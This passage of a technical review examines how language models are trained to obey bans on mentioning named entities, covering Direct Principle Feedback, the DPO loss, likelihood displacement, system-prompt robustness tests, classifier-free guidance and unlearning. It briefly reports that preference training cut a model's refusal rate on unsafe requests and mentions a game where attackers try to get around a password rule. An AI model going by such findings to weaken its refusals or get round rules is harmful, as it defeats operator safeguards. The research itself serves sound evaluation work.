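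They trained two OpenHermes models, which are instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 2, with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). The system prompt banned one entity and told the model to talk about the other. They tested each model on entity pairs that were not in the training data, having it write the last reply again. GPT-4 judged whether the reply mentioned the forbidden entity, directly or indirectly.

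| Model | Mentions without a ban | Mentions with the ban | Net change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 0.33 | 0.36 | +0.13 |
| OpenHermes-7B, trained | 0.34 | 0.17 | −0.92 |
| OpenHermes-13B | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| OpenHermes-13B, trained | 0.34 | 0.15 | −1.07 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.33 | 0.25 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 | 0.33 | 0.13 | −1.19 |

After training, both models mention the forbidden entity about half as often as before when the prompt includes the ban, and just as often as before when it doesn't. They have learned to respond to the ban rather than to avoid such entities in general. Training made the ban strong enough to outweigh any priming caused by the name.

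Castricato and colleagues conclude that their 13B model does as well as GPT-4, and the failure rates are close, at 0.15 and 0.13. But unlike GPT-4, their models were trained on conversations from the same source as the test. All three models still fail in 13 to 17 percent of conversations, which on average is failed suppression.

### Whether the untrained 7B model backfired

The rise from 0.33 to 0.36 in OpenHermes-7B is one of the few published averages that suggest a ban can backfire. The stated error of the difference is 0.013, presumably a standard error, because a 95 percent margin of 0.010 on a rate of one third would require about 8,500 conversations and the test set had only about 3,200. If so, the rise is 2.3 standard errors, which would occur about 2 percent of the time with no effect from the ban.

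That is suggestive, but the real uncertainty may be larger. The test set contained only about 50 entity pairs, and conversations about the same pair probably resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than unrelated ones would. However, comparing the two conditions conversation by conversation could reduce the uncertainty. The rate also rose in only one of the four untrained models, OpenHermes-7B.

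Even if the rise is real, naming X may not have caused it. The ban also named the closest alternative to X, and a model told to talk about Adidas may mention Nike more often for that reason alone. In some conversations the user had already asked about the forbidden entity, so the base rate may include some priming too. At most, this result supports a slight average backfire in one small early model. The zero for OpenHermes-13B could be an average of bans that helped in some conversations and backfired in others.

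### Checks on the training

GPT-4 was a reliable judge. Two of the researchers labelled 200 replies without knowing which model had written them. GPT-4 agreed with one researcher on 98.5 percent of the replies and with the other on 94.5 percent, and the researchers agreed with each other on 95.5 percent.

The criterion may be too strict, though. Castricato and colleagues give an example of a graceful redirection that begins "I am sorry, but I am not an expert in photography" and then recommends techniques for still life painting. If photography was the forbidden topic, the reply mentions it. Some of the remaining failures may therefore be polite refusals that an operator would accept. The untrained models' failures were clearer, because they often answered questions about the forbidden entity as if there were no ban, or answered and then apologised.

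Training had little effect on general ability. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, the 7B model went from 5.19 to 5.28 and the 13B model from 6.28 to 6.09. Their averages on four other benchmarks rose by less than one point. One pass through the data raised the 7B model's avoidance rate on validation conversations from 65.6 to 80.2 percent. Two more passes raised it only to 82.8 percent, so the researchers settled on one.

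They did not test bans on several entities at once or on a whole category. This gap is important because their opening example, American universities, is a category.

### The DPO loss

Earlier methods of preference training first fit a separate model that predicts a reward r for each answer, and then train the language model to earn a high reward. A penalty of strength β keeps the language model π close to a reference model π_ref, usually its own state before this training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. For a given reward, the best possible language model is

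π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, and Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

The method assumes that a rater prefers answer y₊ to answer y₋ with probability σ(r₊ − r₋). Both answers have the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Write a₊ and a₋ for the log-ratios log(π / π_ref) of the preferred and the rejected answer. Training then minimises

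loss = −log σ(β · (a₊ − a₋))

A log-ratio of +1 means that the answer has become about 2.7 times as likely as it was under the reference model. With β = 0.5, the value that Castricato and colleagues used, the loss works out as follows:

| a₊ | a₋ | β · (a₊ − a₋) | Loss | Preferred answer is now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | as likely as before |
| +1 | −2 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 2.7 times as likely |
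| −1 | −4 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.37 times as likely |

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so the last two rows have the same loss even though the preferred answer has become more likely in one and less likely in the other.

β controls how large a gap the training seeks. At β = 0.1, a gap of 3 leaves the loss at 0.55, and it takes a gap of 15 to reach 0.20. Castricato and colleagues chose a fairly high value because they wanted the model to change little apart from obeying the ban.

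### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the outcome in the last row likelihood displacement. The loss falls, but so does the probability of the preferred answers, so other answers must become more probable. The displacement is benign if those other answers are about as good as the preferred one, but Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic if they are much worse.

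They produced both kinds with a single prompt that asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, using one-word answers. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but variants such as "yes" became more likely. Training the smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

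Displacement can also cause harm in more realistic training. When Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a standard set of such requests dropped from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. The training had made the preferred refusals less likely and harmful answers more likely.

Their explanation is that the two answers in a pair are too similar. Each update moves the model's activations towards the output vector for "No" and away from the one for "Never". Whatever the two vectors have in common cancels out, and the remaining difference may have little to do with "No" and may even favour "Yes". For longer answers, they add up the activations from which the model predicts each token and measure similarity as

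S₊ · S₋ − |S₊|²

where S₊ and S₋ are the sums for the preferred and the rejected answer. Pairs with high scores contributed most to the displacement. Removing them from the training data prevented the loss of refusals, and did so better than adding an ordinary training term for the preferred answers.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) also names similar answers as an important cause and finds displacement on both training and test prompts. Direct Principle Feedback produces similar pairs because each preferred reply is an edited version of the rejected one. If both replies in a pair about universities lose probability, another harmless redirection may gain it, but so may a reply that mentions Stanford in different words. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO receives no preference signal about an answer that appears in none of the pairs.

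Castricato and colleagues found that mentions of the forbidden concept fell by half in new conversations. If displacement occurred, most of the probability must have gone to harmless replies. Displacement could also explain why DPO so often led to the wrong kind of answer when Yoon and colleagues trained a model on negated questions.

### Later work on obeying rules

In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used rules that real operators wrote. They collected 1,850 system prompts from two public collections of chatbots, with an average of 5.1 rules each, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write user messages for them. About half of the messages conflict with a rule. They then built nearly 10,000 preference pairs, in which GPT-4o wrote the preferred answer and the rejected answer was the worst of three from a weaker model. They added another 20,000 pairs from existing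 datasets.

They wrote 239 test cases by hand, and about half of these add a list of banned words to the system prompt. This covers bans on several names at once, which Castricato and colleagues had left open. These are the pass rates on the handwritten cases:

| Model | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 47.3% |
| With further supervised fine-tuning | 50.6% |
| With supervised fine-tuning and DPO | 66.9% |
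| With DPO only | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.3% |
| o3-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model | 83.3% |

Training on good examples alone barely helped. Most of the gain came from DPO, which also uses bad examples. DPO alone did best among the trained versions, but it lowered the model's score from 55.5 to 46.9 percent on a game in which attackers try to get around a password rule. Lists of banned words made the test cases harder even for the model with both kinds of training. Mu and colleagues didn't measure how often the models would have used those words without the lists, so the failures can't show that the lists backfired.

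In a separate test, Mu and colleagues gave several commercial models between 1 and 20 rules for a text adventure game. Pass rates approached zero as the number of rules grew, even though the user never tried to override the rules.

Some later methods replace fixed pairs with reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) describes one in which the model writes 16 answers to each prompt and a program rewards those that meet the constraints. In *VerIF* (2025), code checks length, format and keywords, and a language model checks looser requirements such as style. Code can therefore check a ban on a word, but a ban on a topic needs a language model. This training should limit catastrophic displacement, because a bad answer that gained probability would turn up among the samples and earn no reward.

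Developers also still use preference pairs. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO with more than 100,000 pairs, one pass through the data and β = 0.1. People wrote and labelled the pairs for instruction constraints, and the report gives control of answer length as a typical success. *CantTalkAboutThis* (2024) added conversations about staying on topic to the training data of a 15-billion-parameter model. The model scored 7.42 overall on MT-Bench, compared with 7.26 without them, so learning to stay on topic doesn't have to reduce general ability.

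### Strengthening the ban without training

Classifier-free guidance strengthens the effect of a prompt while the model writes. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted it from image generators. The model computes the next token's probability twice, with and without the prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference:

log p̂(w) = log p(w | without) + γ · [log p(w | with) − log p(w | without)]

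The program then rescales the results so they add up to 1. At γ = 1 the model behaves normally, and higher values give the prompt more influence. The second run nearly doubles the computation.

If only the ban differs between the two runs, guidance multiplies the ban's net effect, whether the ban works or backfires. In the invented example from earlier, the base rate was 10 percent, a strong ban lowered it to 5 percent and a weak one raised it to 15. If the other tokens keep their relative proportions, γ = 1.5 lowers the 5 percent to 3.5 and raises the 15 percent to 18.

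Castricato and colleagues tried guidance with γ = 1.5, and no mention rate changed by more than 0.01. In the untrained 13B model, the ban had no average effect for guidance to multiply. The ban did have an effect in the trained models, so it is harder to explain why guidance didn't improve them. Mu and colleagues had more success with the original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which guidance raised from 47.3 to 57.7 percent on their handwritten cases, but the version with both kinds of training improved only from 66.9 to 68.2 percent.

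Sanchez and colleagues also describe a negative prompt, which is text that the model should move away from. A run with this text replaces the run without the prompt. An operator could put "talk about Stanford" in the negative prompt and leave Stanford out of the main prompt. Priming would then help the operator, because the formula moves the answer away from whatever the name makes likely. In the invented example, a bare mention raised X from 10 to 30 percent. Using that mention as the negative prompt, with γ = 1.5, would lower X from 10 to about 5 percent, as much as the strong ban did.

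The published comparisons don't test this use of negative prompts on bans. Mu and colleagues only left the rules or the system prompt out of the second run. Sanchez and colleagues tested negative prompts on the chatbot GPT4All, and people preferred the guided answers in 75 percent of comparisons, but that test was about following system prompts in general.

### Training one concept out

When the aim is to avoid a concept, the training prompts contain no ban. A developer might pair the question "Where should I study?" with two replies, one about Edinburgh and one about Stanford, and mark the Edinburgh reply as better. If the training works, the operator doesn't have to name Stanford in the prompt.

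Avoidance trained in one setting could spread to others. During OpenAI's training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the "Nerdy" personality as with it. A coding assistant trained to leave out goblins might likewise leave them out of a fantasy story. Word lists can also be too broad. When OpenAI searched its training data for other creatures that the model overused, it found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

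Most of the evidence on removing something from a model's weights comes from research on unlearning, where the goal is to make a model unable to answer questions about a subject. One simple objective lowers the probability of the original answers. A version of DPO trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer, while negative preference optimization (NPO) uses only the original answer, as the rejected response. Developers usually add a second objective to preserve answers on other subjects. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the DPO version can make a model say "I don't know" to questions it should still answer, and that NPO gives the model no example of what to say instead.

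*Learning What to Forget* (2026) compares several methods on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The first results column counts the items the model should forget but still gets right in the worst case over several phrasings of the question. The second gives average accuracy on items it should retain, and MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

| Method | Items to forget, worst case | Items to retain, average | MMLU |
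|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.5% | 42.9% | 45.1% |
| DPO | 50.5% | 38.6% | 44.8% |
| NPO | 47.5% | 38.4% | 45.0% |
| ATWU, with learned weights for each token | 37.5% | 37.1% | 45.1% |
| JensUn | 0.0% | 1.1% | 45.4% |

After preference training, the model could still answer about half of the forgotten items when the questions were phrased the right way. In the same comparison, DPO reduced a simpler score by 72 percent but worst-case accuracy by only 44 percent. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) likewise finds that an established benchmark greatly overestimates forgetting. Models revealed more of the supposedly lost knowledge when questions were paraphrased or preceded by questions on retained subjects.

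JensUn removed all the knowledge it was meant to remove, but also nearly all the neighbouring knowledge it was meant to preserve. The MMLU score barely changed, so a model can lose neighbouring knowledge without a noticeable drop on a general benchmark. For the same reason, the stable benchmark scores reported by Castricato and colleagues wouldn't show an operator whether a model told to avoid Nike had become evasive about other sportswear.

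Forgetting through training is often reversible too. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) retrained models on answers they had unlearned, and the knowledge returned quickly in those that had unlearned it through NPO or "I don't know" training. This may not matter to an operator who only wants to keep Stanford out of ordinary replies, but later fine-tuning on texts that mention Stanford might undo the avoidance.

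Paraphrases may get through partly because the training pairs have fixed wording. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) uses a broader signal to suppress a single algorithm. The model writes several answers to each question about the algorithm, and a judge model rewards answers that reveal nothing about it and remain readable. Such a judge can penalise a description of the algorithm even if it never uses the algorithm's name. Other examples in the training data protect the model's general abilities.

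This evidence about avoidance is indirect, because unlearning tests measure how a model answers questions about a concept, while an operator wants to know how often the model brings it up. A model might say "I don't know" when asked who founded Stanford but still recommend Stanford to a student, or stop recommending it but still know who founded it. A direct test would require training avoidance of several concepts and comparing the mention rates with the original model's, with and without a written ban, but no such comparison appears to exist.

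### One model per concept or one for all bans

Castricato and colleagues rejected separate training for each entity because generating a dataset every time would cost too much. Their own figures make this less clear. Generating the final 162,000 conversations took about 2,000 hours on an A100, an Nvidia chip for data centres, or roughly 44 seconds per conversation. If 1,000 conversations were enough to train out one concept, generating them would take about 12 hours. The shared dataset would become cheaper only after about 160 concepts. (Prototyping took another 20,000 to 30,000 hours, but a developer who reuses the method can avoid most of that.)

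Maintaining a model trained to avoid a concept takes more work than training it. Each such model needs its own tests for paraphrases and excessive avoidance, and someone has to store and run it. An operator who urgently needs to forbid mention of a new competitor can't wait for a training run, and one who wants to lift a ban has to go back to an earlier model. With a model that obeys bans in general, the operator can make either change by editing one sentence in the prompt.

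Training a model to avoid a concept makes more sense when hardly anyone wants that concept, such as goblins in code reviews, because the provider can then do it once for all users. But one operator may forbid mentions of Stanford while another runs a chatbot for Stanford applicants, and the two can share a model only if the ban stays in the prompt.
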